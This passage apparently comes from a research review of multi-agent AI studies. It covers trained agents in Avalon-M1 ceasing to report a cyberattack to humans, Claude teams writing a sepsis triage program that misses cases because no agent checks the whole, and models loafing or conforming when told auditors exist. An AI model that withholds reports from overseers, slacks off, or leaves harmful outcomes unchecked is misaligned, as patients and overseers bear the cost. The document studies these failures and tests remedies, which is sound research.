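In the first scenario, each run had eight agents, any of which could have filed a report. The decline in reporting lasted in the first two scenarios. In the third, reporting recovered, and its rate after 200 updates was not significantly different from its rate after 50.

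The agents usually still recognized the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting a human in 97–100% of runs up to update 180, but this fell to 70% at update 200. Zarov and colleagues changed the model playing the other attackers from update 186, which could have affected this late drop. The change can't explain the earlier fall in reporting, which was nearly complete by update 150.

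Zarov and colleagues suggest that agents stopped reporting because training never rewarded it. The deadline may have added to this by favouring agents that spent their time on work that raised the score. Both explanations would also apply to a single agent trained on the same tasks. Testing one agent alone at each checkpoint would help show whether the decline in reporting depends on being in a team, although that agent would still have trained mostly with others.

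### Everyone does their part and nobody checks the whole

An agent may also fail to act because it expects someone else to, which psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*. In another of Avalon-M1's games, eight crew members had air for only six and drew lots to decide who should leave. In 2 of the 30 runs at the final checkpoint, the chosen agents deferred to the group, nobody else volunteered, and the air ran out.

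In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion of responsibility in teams of Claude models that had never trained together. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

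The agents had to choose between safety and cost, because no program could both catch 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients and stay within budget. Catching 27 cases means treating at least 27 patients, which costs $1,445 per patient on average even if the program never treats a healthy one. Even a perfect program could treat only 14 patients within the budget, so it would miss half the cases.

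In the ordinary team, a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a different programmer. Srinivasan and colleagues compared this team with a single agent doing the whole job, both with and without two extra sentences in its instructions about its responsibility for safety. Their target for the team was the range between the two single-agent results, widened to allow for chance. They reason that a single agent's choice shows how an aligned decision-maker with all the facts would handle the trade-off.

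The gap was largest for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, whose team caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent. It was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and no more than about five for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. But greater capability did not always widen the gap. When the task was to choose popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models.

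To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read each agent's record and check whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Although any of the nine agents in a team could have done each of these things, teams using Mythos Preview tested the whole program less often than a single agent did, and were less likely to fix a problem after noticing it.

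This differs from the laziness in ReMA, where the solver stopped doing its share. A programmer can write its own part perfectly and still leave the overall result to others. It may also just be following instructions, since the manager assigned it only one part.

### Naming one agent, or telling everyone

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies. In one, the manager made one programmer the *safety lead*, responsible for the whole system and free to change any file. In another, the manager wrote a document of safety requirements before dividing the work. The table shows how many more sepsis cases teams under each arrangement caught than the ordinary team, averaged over models. The last column shows the gain left after adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

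| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team (points) | Gain after adjustment (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the gain from the safety lead disappears after the adjustment, which suggests the lead worked by getting an agent to check and repair the whole program. The gain from the document hardly changes, so the document probably made the programmers more cautious within their own parts.

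This analysis can't prove that checking caused the improvement. The model that read the records also had each program's results, which could have influenced its judgments, although it had to support them with quotations. On the news task, the same three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

The results of the remedies are stronger evidence. On the sepsis task, the safety lead alone brought teams up to the single agents' level with three of the five models, but only the lead and document together did so reliably. On the news task, teams with both came within a few points of the single agent for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained eight points behind. Opus 4.1 teams with an independent ethics lead also scored higher on ethics than a single agent when writing consulting proposals.

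Making every programmer personally responsible for safety did not reliably work. Neither did having agents review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A named lead has a reason to inspect the whole system and the authority to change it.

Asking everyone to watch for problems can also reduce a team's output. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, had untrained teams of four agents make soup in a video game, sometimes with one saboteur that secretly worked badly. Telling the non-saboteurs to identify who was causing problems helped teams with the most disruptive saboteur, but it reduced output by 37.5% in teams with no saboteur.

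For Avalon-M1, diffusion of responsibility alone can't explain why reports to humans became rarer, because group size stayed the same. But training may have made agents more inclined to leave reporting to one another. One test would be to make a single agent responsible for reporting. If this explanation is right, reports should become more common again.

### Is it enough to believe in a group?

An agent might work less hard just because it thinks others will check its answer. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested this by telling single models about auditors that did not exist. Each model had to find an identification number by following three linked facts through a long log, and the prompt always suggested a wrong number. They surrounded this task with text from three benchmarks.

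In some runs the model had no auditors. In others, it had one auditor, who would correct its errors but had not endorsed any answer. When there were two or more auditors, the prompt also stated that they had unanimously agreed on the wrong number.

| Model and source of the surrounding text | No auditors (% correct) | One auditor (% correct) | Two agreeing auditors (% correct) | Five agreeing auditors (% correct) |
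|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, software issues | 100 | 97 | 23 | 37 |
| GPT-5.4, conversations | 98 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, assistant tasks | 97 | 95 | 59 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, software issues | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Belief in a single auditor was usually harmless, changing accuracy by no more than four points in eight of the nine combinations of model and text. Accuracy fell sharply when the prompt claimed that several auditors agreed on a wrong answer, except for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

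Shehata and Li call this a bystander effect, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of bystanders. The second auditor and the false agreement always appeared together, and no condition had several auditors who had endorsed nothing. Accuracy also usually rose again between two and five auditors, whereas people tend to do less as a group grows.

GPT-5.4's behaviour in the software setting looks more like conformity than loafing. With two auditors, it often cited the facts needed for the right answer in its reasoning, but it adopted the auditors' number 74% of the time. The dissenters in medical teams gave in to a majority in much the same way.

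The clearest sign of loafing is GPT-5.4's drop from 98% to 25% in the conversation setting, with one auditor who had endorsed nothing. It adopted the wrong number in only 7% of these runs and usually ignored it, so it seems to have abandoned the task rather than copied an answer. A model trained individually can therefore loaf when someone else is expected to check its work, but this happened in only one of the nine combinations. Running the same test on Avalon-M1's checkpoints, with several auditors who endorse nothing, would show whether training in a team makes loafing more common.
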